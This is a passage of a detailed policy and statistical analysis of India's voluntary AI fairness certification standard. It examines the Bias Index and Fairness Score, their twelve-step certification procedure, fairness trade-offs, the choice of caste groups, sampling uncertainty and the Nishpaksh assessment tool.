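The indexes are 0.1864 for race, 0.3114 for gender and 0.4948 for marital status. Their squares average 0.1255, and the square root of that is 0.3543. Subtracting this from 1 gives a Fairness Score of 0.6457. A perfectly fair system would score 1.

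Squaring removes the sign of each gap, so neither number shows which group is at a disadvantage. It also gives large gaps much more weight than small ones. In the race example, disparate impact alone supplies 93% of the total, while the three metrics that describe the model's predictions together supply about 1.5%. The Bias Index of 0.1864 therefore mostly reflects income differences between racial groups in America in 1994, and very little of the model's behavior. Such a bad result might be a useful warning about the data, but a buyer could easily read it as a judgment of the product.

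### The twelve-step certification procedure

Agarwal and colleagues also set out how an outside agency could use these numbers to issue a certificate. Their procedure has twelve steps:

1. Identify the protected attributes in the dataset.
2. Identify the privileged and unprivileged groups for each attribute.
3. Set a tolerance band for each attribute, ideally a fixed one so that systems can be compared.
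4. Calculate statistical parity difference and disparate impact on the training data, and check them against the band.
5. Train the system on those data.
6. Run it on separate test data and record the outcomes.
7. Calculate the three prediction metrics and check them against the band.
8. Plot all the metrics on a graph to see whether any falls outside.
9. Calculate the Bias Indexes and the Fairness Score.
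10. Decide on this basis whether to issue the certificate.
11. If the developer withholds the training data, skip steps 4 and 5, use test data that are close to unbiased and state on the certificate what the agency did not check.
12. Repeat the certification periodically.

The first two steps can change the result considerably. In the UCI Adult example, leaving out marital status would raise the Fairness Score from 0.65 to 0.74. Swapping the "privileged" and "unprivileged" labels for race would raise that attribute's Bias Index from 0.19 to 0.30, because the disparate impact of 0.60 would become 1.67, which is further from 1. Agarwal and colleagues ask who should decide on the protected attributes and warn that someone could choose the groups to get a favourable result, but they leave both problems to later research.

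Step 10 is also imprecise, because the procedure has no rule for a system that has a good overall score but one metric outside the band. By contrast, a router that exceeds the power density limit fails its laboratory test regardless of its other results.

Step 11 covers developers who withhold their training data, as Agarwal and colleagues expect some to do because the data may be confidential or contain personal information. They suggest that the law could oblige developers to share the data for certain uses. Without it, the agency assesses only the model's predictions, and its score has a different meaning. If the UCI Adult figures included only the three prediction metrics, the Bias Index for race would fall from 0.19 to 0.03 and the Fairness Score would rise from 0.65 to 0.79. These figures are illustrations, since an agency following step 11 would also use more balanced test data, but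 they cast doubt on the paper's claim that the Fairness Score can still be used to compare systems when assessors use different metrics.

Step 12 is needed because some systems keep learning from new data after certification and may pick up new biases. The paper recommends periodic recertification but doesn't suggest an interval.

### Testing the score on seven datasets

To show that the procedure works, Agarwal and colleagues applied it to seven versions of three public datasets: UCI Adult, German Credit, and an insurance company's records of which health insurance customers were interested in buying vehicle insurance.

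They randomly assigned 85% of the records to training and 15% to testing. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. In four of the seven versions, they balanced the data for one protected attribute by removing some records and creating artificial ones until both groups had equal shares of favourable outcomes. They then trained a new model and repeated the calculations.

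They allow a tolerance of 10%, so a Bias Index of up to 0.1 counts as unbiased and a Fairness Score of at least 0.9 counts as fair. For comparison, they cite a 1978 American hiring guideline, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests adverse impact. They accept that the right tolerance depends on the use. Whether fairness can have a fixed pass mark at all is disputed.

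| Dataset | Balanced for | Bias Index: race | Bias Index: gender | Bias Index: marital status | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | Nothing | 0.186 | 0.311 | 0.495 | 0.6457 |
| UCI Adult | Gender | 0.201 | 0.045 | 0.473 | 0.7025 |
| UCI Adult | Race | 0.049 | 0.304 | 0.521 | 0.6508 |
| UCI Adult | Marital status | 0.165 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.8909 |
| German Credit | Nothing | – | 0.104 | – | 0.8963 |
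| German Credit | Gender | – | 0.086 | – | 0.9136 |
| Health insurance | Nothing | – | 0.112 | – | 0.8878 |

The score rose every time the researchers balanced the data, and they conclude that the experiment validates the score and the procedure. Only the balanced version of the German Credit dataset reached 0.9.

That one pass is doubtful because balancing widened the gap between men's and women's false positive rates from 13.3 to 16.7 percentage points, well outside the 10% band. The overall score still improved because balancing had brought both training-data metrics to their ideal values.

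The same effect runs through all four balanced versions. Balancing guarantees a perfect result on two of the five metrics, so the Bias Index tends to fall whether or not the new model treats people more equally. Recalculating the index from the three prediction metrics alone separates the two effects:

| Attribute balanced | Full index, before → after | Predictions only, before → after |
|---|---|---|
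| Race (UCI Adult) | 0.186 → 0.049 | 0.029 → 0.063 |
| Gender (UCI Adult) | 0.311 → 0.045 | 0.111 → 0.058 |
| Marital status (UCI Adult) | 0.495 → 0.063 | 0.338 → 0.081 |
| Gender (German Credit) | 0.104 → 0.086 | 0.104 → 0.112 |

Balancing made the model's errors more equal for gender and marital status in the UCI Adult data. It made them less equal for race, and for gender in the German Credit data. The full index improved in all four cases. The comparison is rough because the paper does not make clear whether the researchers balanced the data before or after setting the test records aside. If they balanced it before, the old and new models were tested on different records. Even so, the experiment provides better evidence that the score detects imbalance in training data than that it detects unfair decisions.

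Agarwal and colleagues also report that reducing bias for one attribute tends to reduce it for the others. The clearest case was balancing for marital status, which cut the Bias Index for gender from 0.311 to 0.069, probably because most of the married people in the dataset were men. The other results are mixed, since balancing for gender slightly increased the index for race, and balancing for race increased it for marital status.

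The insurance data produced the opposite problem, a failing score for a model whose errors barely differed between women and men. All three prediction metrics were within about one percentage point of zero, and the paper finds no significant gender bias, but the score of 0.8878 is below the paper's threshold. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from a disparate impact of 0.75. The "favourable outcome" here was a customer's interest in buying vehicle insurance, and the rates were roughly 10% for women and 14% for men, so the gap may simply mean that a smaller share of women wanted the product. An assessor could not tell from the score whether that matters and would have to understand the business.

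### Where certification stands in late 2026

The standard was voluntary when TEC published it, and no later rule making it compulsory is known. India had no AI-specific law in 2025, when Agarwal and Nene found that fairness certification was still under discussion and the use of university laboratories had only been proposed. A search in late 2026 found no certificate issued under the standard, though a developer could have obtained one without announcing it.

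TEC has put much of its effort into partnerships. It signed an agreement with the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology, Delhi, on 3 November 2023, according to Communications Today's *TEC and IIIT Delhi collaborate to drive trustworthy AI innovation*. The Centre for Artificial Intelligence leads the institute's work. TEC's partners also include Amrita University and the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune, as *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development* reports.

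A different part of the government, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, funds the development of tools. In October 2024, its IndiaAI programme selected eight projects on responsible AI, with themes that included an auditing tool and an ethical certification framework. The ministry is also paying for Nishpaksh, the tool that the Delhi institute is developing with TEC. Agarwal and Nene consider public funding important because free fairness toolkits already exist, so a new one is hard to develop at a profit. Those toolkits do not calculate the Bias Index or the Fairness Score. In January 2026, two and a half years after the standard appeared, Prakash and colleagues wrote that practical tools for applying it "remain largely absent".

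A study group of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has listed both scores as fairness metrics in a draft on evaluating voice chatbots. In India, TEC may not be the only body setting standards in this area. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025) is a draft that would adopt an international technical report on AI bias word for word as an Indian standard. The bureau took comments until the end of November 2025.

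TEC is also preparing a companion standard on robustness, meaning how well an AI system keeps working when its inputs contain errors or someone attacks it. The standard would be voluntary and cover telecom networks and digital infrastructure. TEC took comments until 15 December 2024, and Agarwal and Nene described the work as still in progress in 2025. No published version had surfaced by late 2026. In December 2025, *India’s Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents* (Bansal, 2025) reported that TEC had finished a separate standard for recording failures and harms caused by AI systems.

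## Whether fairness can be given a pass mark

The case for telecom-style approval depends on an authority being able to state the requirement as a measurable pass mark. India's fairness standard includes many measurements, and the 2022 paper behind its scores proposes a pass mark, a Fairness Score of 0.9. It is harder to explain why a system scoring 0.91 deserves a certificate and one scoring 0.89 does not.

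Radio limits involve some judgement too. A phone's radio energy heats body tissue, and India's limit of 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over one gram of tissue, keeps the heating well below harmful levels. European countries allow 2 watts per kilogram, averaged over ten grams, so physics alone does not determine the exact number. But both limits guard against the same physical harm, and absorbing less energy is never worse for the user's body, so a cautious regulator can tighten the limit without making the phone less safe in some other way.

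Tightening the limit on one fairness metric can push another past its limit, and people who sincerely want fair treatment disagree about which metric matters. Setting a fairness limit for loan approvals means deciding how much inequality a lender may leave in place and who bears the burden of reducing it. These are moral and legal questions that a laboratory cannot answer by measuring more carefully.

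### Where the 10% band comes from

Agarwal and colleagues justify their 10% tolerance by saying that no system can be perfectly unbiased and by citing the American four-fifths rule, which tolerates 20%. They do not explain how they get from 20% in American hiring to 10% for AI systems in general. They also write that inflexible thresholds are impractical because interpreting the numbers is often subjective, yet their certification procedure recommends a fixed band.

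The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a group's selection rate suggests adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's. In an example from *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), an employer picks four of ten male applicants and three of ten female applicants. The ratio of the rates is 0.75, which suggests adverse impact, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. The guidelines make exceptions for small numbers like these.

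Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that falling below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find that an employer discriminated unlawfully. Regulators with limited resources use the rule out of court, and only for employment. A court first has to decide whom to compare. For firefighters serving Brooklyn, the comparison might be with the borough's population or with all of New York City's. The court gives more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule. The employer can then argue that the practice serves a business need. In lending, regulators may ask whether a less discriminatory model would have served the bank well enough.

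In America this number is a reason to ask further questions, but Agarwal and colleagues use it to support a pass mark for products.

The rule also changed when computer scientists turned it into a metric. Watkins and colleagues point out that the original compares every group with the group that has the highest rate, while the common software version divides the minority's rate by the majority's. If the minority has the higher rate, the ratio is above 1, so the 0.8 threshold never flags the majority's disadvantage.

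The US government is now abandoning the guidelines. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The government's personnel office then deleted references to them from federal hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, also planned to rescind its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that final action is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027.

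The legal argument continues. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* describes a response from former agency leaders, who argue that the Supreme Court has long treated this part of Title VII as enforceable. They also object that the Justice Department relies heavily on one justice's opinion, which no other justice joined.

None of this binds India, but it shows that the 0.8 threshold is a policy choice, which one administration adopted and another can withdraw. A test method for a router's Ethernet port is different, because TEC can borrow it from another country without following that country's constitutional disputes.

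### When groups start from different places

Suppose a bank's model decides which applicants get a loan, and applicants in group A repay more often than those in group B. The share of a group that would repay is its base rate. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that unequal base rates make some fairness conditions incompatible. They considered a model that gives each person a risk score and asked for three things:

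- Among people with the same score, the same share repays in each group, and that share matches the score.
- People who would repay receive the same average score in each group.
- People who would not repay receive the same average score in each group.

No model can meet all three fairness criteria unless the base rates are equal across groups or its predictions are perfect. A model can come close to meeting all three only if it comes close to one of those exceptions. Agarwal and colleagues cite this paper when they mention a possible trade-off in combining metrics, but they do not work out what it means for their own score.

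Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives a version for yes-or-no decisions, using an identity that holds for any group and any model that approves someone who repays:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the bank, the symbols mean:

- **p** is the base rate, the share of the group that would repay.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who repay.
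- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be repayers whom the model rejects.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model approves.

The identity follows from the definitions of the rates. If a share p of a group would repay, the model correctly approves p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct approval there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group that the model wrongly approves. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share that would default, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ.

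In this example, the model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 500 | 300 |
| Would repay, and approved | 400 | 240 |
| All approved | 500 | 300 |
| Would default, but approved | 100 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20 | 60 ÷ 700 = 0.086 |

In both groups, 80% of approved borrowers repay, and borrowers who would repay have an 80% chance of getting a loan. But the false positive rates differ by 11.4 percentage points, which is outside the 10% band.

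The bank could close the gap by approving 80 more people from group B who would default. Then 37% of its borrowers from group B would default, compared with 20% of those from group A. The bank would lose money, and the extra borrowers would have debts they could not pay.

A tolerance band reduces the problem. With these values of PPV and FNR and a base rate of one half in group A, the gap stays within ten points as long as group B's base rate is at least one third. A regulator could require all these kinds of equality, within a band, when groups are fairly similar. The requirement becomes impossible to meet where groups differ most, which is also where people are most likely to ask for a fairness test.

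The five metrics in the Indian score do not include PPV, so this exact conflict does not arise within the score. Leaving PPV out is still a choice, and it means a model could pass even if an approval carried very different risks in the two groups.

Prakash and colleagues run into a different conflict in Nishpaksh, the tool for applying the standard, because they compare how often the model gives each group the favourable prediction. With T for the true positive rate and W for the false positive rate, a group's approval rate is p × T + (1 − p) × W. If both groups have the same T and W, the approval rates differ by:

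(base rate of A − base rate of B) × (T − W)

T − W measures how well the model separates repayers from defaulters. When base rates differ, a model with equal error rates can therefore have equal approval rates only if it cannot tell the two apart at all. For base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, two models with equal error rates across the groups compare like this:

| Model | T | W | Approved, A | Approved, B | Ratio |
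|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| Less accurate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |

Of the two models, only the less accurate one meets the four-fifths threshold, so a developer trying to meet it could do so by making a model less accurate.

### A perfect model that fails

Now suppose the bank had a model that never made a mistake. Using the same base rates, 50% of group A and 30% of group B carry the favourable label in the training data. The statistical parity difference is −0.2 and the disparate impact is 0.6, which is 0.4 from its ideal. The three metrics that compare errors are all zero because there are no errors. The Bias Index is:

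√[(0.2² + 0.4² + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5] = 0.2

If this is the only protected attribute, the Fairness Score is 0.8 and the model fails. The imperfect model from the lending example, which was wrong about 320 of its 2,000 applicants, scores almost the same:

| Model | All five metrics | Training data withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| 320 errors in 2,000 | 0.792 | 0.926 |

The two models' similar scores are not a defect in themselves, because the score was not meant to measure accuracy. The last column is more troubling because it shows that, without the training data, the certifying agency would pass both models on their scores, even though the second model's gap in false positive rates is outside the band. The certificate should mention the missing checks, but a buyer who sees only a score on a label, the format nasscom suggested, could easily overlook them.

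There is a good argument for failing the perfect model, because "no errors" only means that its predictions match the records. If prejudiced loan officers marked reliable borrowers from group B as bad risks, the model has copied their prejudice, and a metric based on the training data is the only part of the score that would reveal it. But the score would also be 0.8 if the records were accurate and the gap came from differences in income. An assessor needs to know how the bank produced its records to tell the two cases apart.

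The same weakness appears in a real case, the vehicle insurance model, which scored 0.8878 without significant gender bias. Its disparate impact would also fall below four-fifths, even though no employer or insurer had selected anyone.

### What an average can conceal

A system can also pass when it should not. Suppose an assessor checks four protected attributes and finds a Bias Index of 0.17 for caste, above the 0.1 limit, and zero for the other three. The Fairness Score is nevertheless:

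1 − √[(0.17² + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4] = 0.915

That is a pass. In general, if only one attribute has a problem, the system reaches 0.9 if that attribute's index is at most 0.1 × √m, where m is the number of attributes. This limit is 0.1 for one attribute, 0.2 for four and 0.3 for nine. A developer could therefore improve a score by adding attributes on which the system treats everyone alike. Adding three would raise the perfect loan model's score from 0.8 to 0.9 without changing any of its decisions.

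The Bias Index dilutes large gaps in the same way. An attribute with a 40-point gap in false positive rates, no gap in true positive rates and balanced training data has an index of 0.2. If three other attributes each had an index of 0, the system would still score 0.9.

An agency following the twelve steps would see such a gap, because it also checks each metric against the band. It could solve the averaging problem by refusing a certificate whenever any metric falls outside the band, as with a router. However, the perfect loan model would then fail on both parity difference and disparate impact, so the stricter rule needs a more careful choice of metrics.

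A pass mark also needs agreement about what counts as zero bias. Prakash and colleagues tested Nishpaksh on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants in the United States, and trained one model as a "fair" baseline. They describe the baseline as close to parity, but in their published figures it has larger gaps than the model they built to show racial bias. Its statistical parity difference is 0.187, compared with 0.106 for the biased model, and its equal opportunity difference is 0.226, compared with 0.094. They calculate the Bias Index as the distance from the baseline's values, whereas Agarwal and colleagues use the ideal values. Under Prakash and colleagues' formula, on the five metrics they report, a model with no gaps would receive a Bias Index of 0.38, and an exact copy of the baseline would receive zero. A developer could pass or fail depending on which formula the laboratory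 used.

### Choosing the groups in India

TEC can list the frequency bands in which a router must pass, but listing the groups across which an AI system must be fair is more contentious. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene give race, gender and age as examples of protected attributes. Prakash and colleagues name caste, region and economic background as sensitive in India.

Caste fits poorly into a comparison between one privileged group and one unprivileged group. Indian law recognises several categories, including the Scheduled Castes, communities that others long treated as untouchable, and the Other Backward Classes, a much larger and more varied category. A hypothetical hiring system has these results:

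| Applicants | Number | Interviewed | Ratio to the top rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither category | 1,000 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Other Backward Classes | 800 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Scheduled Castes | 200 | 24% | 0.60 |
| The two categories combined | 1,000 | 33.6% | 0.84 |

If an assessor combines the two disadvantaged categories, the ratio is above four-fifths, even though applicants from the Scheduled Castes are interviewed at only 60% of the top rate. The original American rule compares each group with the group with the highest rate, so applying it would have revealed this disparity.

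Equal outcomes or equal errors may not be the right ideal. India's constitution forbids the state to discriminate by caste but allows it to reserve public jobs for disadvantaged groups. If a public employer lawfully sets a lower cut-off score for reserved posts, its error rates will differ between groups by design. Reservation is an example of the needs-based fairness that nasscom described in 2022. A threshold for public hiring would have to allow for reservation, though one for private lending might not.

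The assessor also has to know each person's group. An employer that never recorded caste cannot calculate the gap in outcomes between castes, even if its model can infer caste from surnames or home districts. Nishpaksh includes a step for finding such proxies. This step can show that a model has access to information about caste, but measuring the gap still requires data on the caste of the people affected.

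### Who could set the mark

The best reply to these problems is that AI systems don't all need the same pass mark, just as indoor and outdoor routers don't need the same power limit. The Reserve Bank of India could choose a metric and a tolerance for loan models, and another regulator could choose different ones for insurance. nasscom proposed trials with sector regulators and asked TEC to include examples showing which metrics suit which uses.

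The standard's second step, choosing metrics and thresholds, allows this, and Nishpaksh lets its user select both by sector. But that user may be the developer, whereas a public regulator would at least have to defend its choice to courts, parliament and the people affected.

Choosing one metric also removes the mathematical conflict. If the Reserve Bank required equal true positive rates, the imperfect loan model would pass, because reliable borrowers in both groups have an 80% chance of approval. The gap in false positive rates would remain, but the regulator would have accepted it openly. Someone who cared most about equal approval rates would still think the result unfair. The regulator can set the legal requirement despite that disagreement, much as governments do with speed limits.

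BSA, the software lobby group, told TEC in March 2022 that it is generally impossible to satisfy all the fairness metrics at once. It added that TEC had noted this in its own consultation document. TEC therefore knew of the problem before it wrote the standard. BSA asked for guidance on choosing metrics rather than a prescribed set, and for impact assessments, in which a company identifies its system's risks and records how it will reduce them.

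BSA's members sell AI software and have an interest in avoiding fixed limits. Their mathematical point is correct, but it supports choosing a metric in advance at least as well as it supports having no limit. An impact assessment can uncover problems that no metric covers, such as a badly framed question on an application form. But without a threshold, a rejected applicant may be able to read about a large gap and still be unable to point to a rule the company has broken.

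A laboratory could instead certify the measurements without declaring a pass, publishing every metric for every group and leaving the judgement to the buyer. IEEE (2025), an international engineering association, has a similar standard, IEEE 3198-2025. Its published summary covers definitions of fairness, metrics and the conditions for testing them, and mentions no pass mark. Separate figures would show what the Fairness Score hides by averaging. They would help a large bank more than a small employer, which may have no one who can interpret fifteen numbers and wanted a certificate so that it would not have to. A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting a binding limit on one metric and requiring developers to disclose the rest.

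Europe has not yet set a pass mark either. Agarwal and Nene observe that the European Union's AI Act requires bias assessments for high-risk systems without specifying detailed benchmarks. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, to fill in some of the detail. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists a draft dated November 2026. According to its summary, the standard covers bias in data, models and whole systems, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

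For that kind of bias, the companies that build and use a system help define what counts as a fault. An independent laboratory could still test rigorously whether the system meets their specification, but a loan applicant would learn from the certificate only that the bank and its supplier had kept to a limit they chose themselves. The same would be true of an Indian certificate if the developer chose the thresholds in the standard's second step, so the applicant would need to see the limit as well as the result.

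## Whether two laboratories would reach the same result

Suppose a regulator settles on equal opportunity difference, the gap between two groups' true positive rates, as the metric for loan models and sets a limit of 0.1. Two laboratories test the same model, and one reports 0.07 while the other reports 0.13. The model passes at the first laboratory and fails at the second, so the developer will take its next model to the first.

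Telecom laboratories also get different results, because no two power meters give exactly the same reading. They have spent decades keeping these differences small and working out how large they are.

### How telecom laboratories keep their answers close

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, and accreditation bodies use it to judge a laboratory's competence. A laboratory that follows a published method must show that it can carry the method out properly, and one that invents or alters a method must validate it, for instance by measuring items whose true values it already knows.

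A telecom test laboratory's instruments need traceable calibration. An unbroken chain of comparisons with increasingly accurate instruments connects its power meter to a national standard. Each comparison has a known error, so laboratories in Chennai and Munich can measure power on the same decibel scale.

The laboratory must also work out its measurement uncertainty, the range within which the true value plausibly lies. It lists whatever could shift the reading, estimates each contribution and combines them. If the meter, the cables and the position of the antenna contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 decibels, the combined figure is:

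√(0.5² + 0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.7 decibels

Doubling the standard uncertainty of about 0.7 decibels gives a range of 1.4 decibels either way, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time. If a router measures 29.5 dBm against a limit of 30, its real power could be anywhere from 28.1 to 30.9. ISO/IEC 17025 therefore requires a decision rule, which says in advance how the uncertainty affects the verdict. This router passes under a lenient rule that compares only the reading with the limit, but fails under a strict rule that first adds the uncertainty to the reading.

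Proficiency testing checks whether all this works. An organiser sends one item to many laboratories, each measures it without seeing the others' answers, and the organiser compares the results. One common score is:

Eₙ = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ √(U₁² + U₂²)

U₁ and U₂ are the 95% uncertainties of the laboratory's result and of the reference value. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. If a laboratory reports 27.0 ± 1.4 dBm for a router whose reference value is 25.2 ± 0.5 dBm, its score is 1.2, so it has either measured badly or understated its uncertainty.

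### What could take the place of a calibrated meter

| Requirement | For a router | Nearest equivalent for a fairness test |
|---|---|---|
| Valid method | Published test procedure | Fixed code that gives the right answer on cases with known answers |
| Traceable calibration | Chain of comparisons to a national standard | Reference dataset with checked outcomes and group labels |
| Stated uncertainty | Range in decibels | Interval around every metric |
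| Proficiency testing | One router sent to many laboratories | One reference model sent to many laboratories |

In some ways the fairness laboratory has the easier job. A model is a file, so an organiser can send identical copies to fifty laboratories on the same day. If they all run a loan model on the same records with the same code, they should get the same yes-or-no answers and metrics that match to the last decimal place, which no router test can achieve.

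The reference dataset is harder. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) write in *One Model Many Scores* that the most popular dataset in fairness research is UCI Adult, the census data that Agarwal and colleagues used for four of their seven tests. They also point out that its threshold for a favourable outcome, an income above $50,000, is arbitrary and strongly affects how accurate predictions are for certain groups, which biases the fairness metrics. Two laboratories using UCI Adult could agree on a fairness score that would have been different with a threshold of $40,000.

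A router from any maker plugs into the same test equipment, but a loan model accepts only the inputs it was built for. If a bank's model needs forty facts about each applicant and the reference dataset has only twenty, the laboratory can't run the model on it.

### A test with 46 women in it

Even with perfect code and perfect records, a fairness metric is an estimate from a sample of people. The German Credit test in the 2022 paper shows how much this matters. Agarwal and colleagues tested their model on 15% of the records, which is 150 people out of 1,000. They do not report how many were women. In its usual coding, the dataset contains 310 women, of whom 201 are good credit risks, and 690 men, of whom 499 are. A typical random test set would therefore look like this:

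| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Good risks | 30 | 75 |
| Bad risks | 16 | 29 |
| All | 46 | 104 |

The equal opportunity difference compares the 30 women in the top row with the 75 men. With T for the true positive rate and n for the number of good risks in each group, its standard error is:

√[Tₚ(1 − Tₚ) ÷ nₚ + Tᵤ(1 − Tᵤ) ÷ nᵤ]

The paper gives the gap, 0.0679, but not the two approval rates used to calculate it. If the model correctly approved 90% of good-risk men and 83% of good-risk women, the gap's standard error is √(0.0012 + 0.0047), or 0.077, and its 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 0.15. Other plausible rates give margins between 0.13 and 0.17.

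The true gap could be anywhere from about 8 points in women's favour to 22 points in men's. If two laboratories tested the same model, each on its own sample of 150 people from the same population, their results could easily differ by 20 points, twice the regulator's limit.

The false-positive-rate difference is even less reliable, because it depends on only 16 women and 29 men. If the rates are 60% for men and 47% for women, the uncertainty is about 0.30 either way, which is larger than the published gap of 0.1333.

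These errors affect the Fairness Score, which has a pass mark of 0.9. The original model failed with 0.8963 and the balanced one passed with 0.9136. Varying only the original model's false-positive gap across its plausible range moves its score from below 0.8 to about 0.93. Both published scores are well within those two scores.

A different decision on a single applicant could have changed the original model's result from a fail to a pass. If the model had approved one more of the 30 good-risk women, it would have passed with a score of about 0.903. If it had instead wrongly approved one more of the 16 bad-risk women, it would have passed with about 0.915, a higher score than the balanced model's.

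Chance also pushes the score upward. The Bias Index squares every gap, so random gaps in favour of women and of men both count as bias instead of cancelling out. A model trained on perfectly balanced data that approved 88% of good risks and 55% of bad risks among both women and men would have a true index of zero. On test sets of this size, its measured index would typically be near 0.085, and it would exceed the 0.1 limit and fail somewhat more than one time in five. The balanced model's published index was 0.0864, about what chance alone would produce.

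*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) reports swings of this kind in practice. The researchers trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates, using ten random splits of the data into training and test records. On the German Credit dataset, logistic regression had an average gap of 9.22%, the worst of the four types, but on one split its gap was only 0.80% and it looked like the best. On mortgage records from Boston, logistic regression averaged 20.08%, about twice the gap of the others, but on one split it again looked the fairest, with a gap of 6.74%.

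Each split also produced a newly trained model, so some of the variation came from retraining and not from the choice of test records. The distinction matters little to a certifier following the twelve-step procedure, which has the system trained before testing and does not specify the split. A developer free to choose the split can try ten and submit the best. Black and colleagues call this d-hacking, after p-hacking, the practice of rerunning an analysis until the result looks statistically significant. They stress that it can happen by accident, when a developer tries one split, gets a good result and stops.

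### Twenty-eight ways to test one model

More data would shrink the sampling error, but it would not make two laboratories choose the same analysis. Simson and colleagues measured the effect of that choice using American census data and models that predict who has public health insurance. They trained 61,440 models. Then they evaluated every one in 28 ways without changing any of its predictions, by combining three decisions:

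- whether to compare white people with everyone else, or every racial group with every other
- whether to leave certain small groups out of the test
- which of seven populations to test on, such as everyone, citizens only, or residents of Los Angeles

Their metric was the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, which runs from 0 for equal treatment to 1 for maximum inequality. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One model of middling variability scored 0.638 on the researchers' standard evaluation and 0 on another.

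That result is alarming, but it overstates how much two honest laboratories would differ. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving groups out, and a laboratory certifying a national product would have no good reason to test it only in Los Angeles. Tiny groups probably also cause much of the spread. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data, and a rate based on a handful of people can be 0% or 100% by chance. When the metric is the largest gap between any two groups, one such rate can determine the result.

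The first decision, how to divide people into groups, is different because a competent assessor could defend either answer. Agarwal and colleagues compared white people with everyone else, which gives larger samples and a more stable result but may hide bad treatment of a particular minority. Another laboratory could divide people differently and still be following the same procedure.

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how someone could deliberately exploit this freedom, either by adding and removing protected attributes or by trying different metrics until one gives a good result. The Fairness Score can be manipulated by the first method.

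### Nishpaksh, the tool for the Indian standard

The obvious remedy is for every laboratory to run the same software. One candidate is Nishpaksh, a web dashboard that Prakash and colleagues published in January 2026. It takes the user through the standard's three steps. In a questionnaire, the user rates risk on a five-point scale in seven areas, including the data, the model, the user interface, human oversight and conditions after deployment. The user then chooses metrics and thresholds, and the tool runs the model and compiles a report with the answers, charts and scores. IIIT Delhi has put the source code on GitHub and on AI Kosh, the government's platform for AI resources, so any laboratory can run or check it.

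Nishpaksh also addresses sampling error, which the 2022 procedure leaves out. It uses the bootstrap, a way of estimating uncertainty from the test records. The software draws a new set of records from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculates the metric. After doing this many times, it reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. On the German Credit test set, this would have shown how uncertain a result based on only 46 women is. It would not have shown that the result changes with a different grouping or dataset, so the bootstrap covers only one source of uncertainty, whereas a radio laboratory would list them all.

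For their test on the COMPAS criminal records, Prakash and colleagues trained three logistic regression models: a "fair" baseline with a constraint meant to equalise the groups' rates of favourable predictions, a model exposed to racial bias and a model exposed to gender bias. The paper's text gives single values without intervals, and no Bias Index or Fairness Score for any of the three:

| Metric (0 is ideal) | "Fair" baseline | Race-bias model | Gender-bias model |
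|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Disparate impact minus 1 | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalized odds, as published | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |
| Equalized odds, from the paper's formula | 0.352 | 0.148 | 0.546 |

A calibration laboratory would use the baseline model as its reference item, but the baseline is further from parity than the race-bias model on all five published metrics. Its training constraint should have brought the statistical parity difference close to zero, but the measured value was 0.187. A laboratory that got this reading would stop and find out whether the item or the instrument was faulty. Perhaps the constraint didn't work, or someone swapped two columns.

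The last row gives recalculated values for equalized odds. Prakash and colleagues define equalized odds as the sum of the absolute gaps in false positive and true positive rates. The average odds difference is half the sum of the same two gaps. For the baseline, the true-positive gap is 0.226 and the average is 0.176, so the false-positive gap must be 0.126, and equalized odds should be 0.352. The published figure is half that, and the other two published figures are also half their recalculated values.

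A larger effect comes from measuring the Bias Index from the baseline model, as Nishpaksh does, instead of from the ideal values. Applied to the published figures, the two definitions give:

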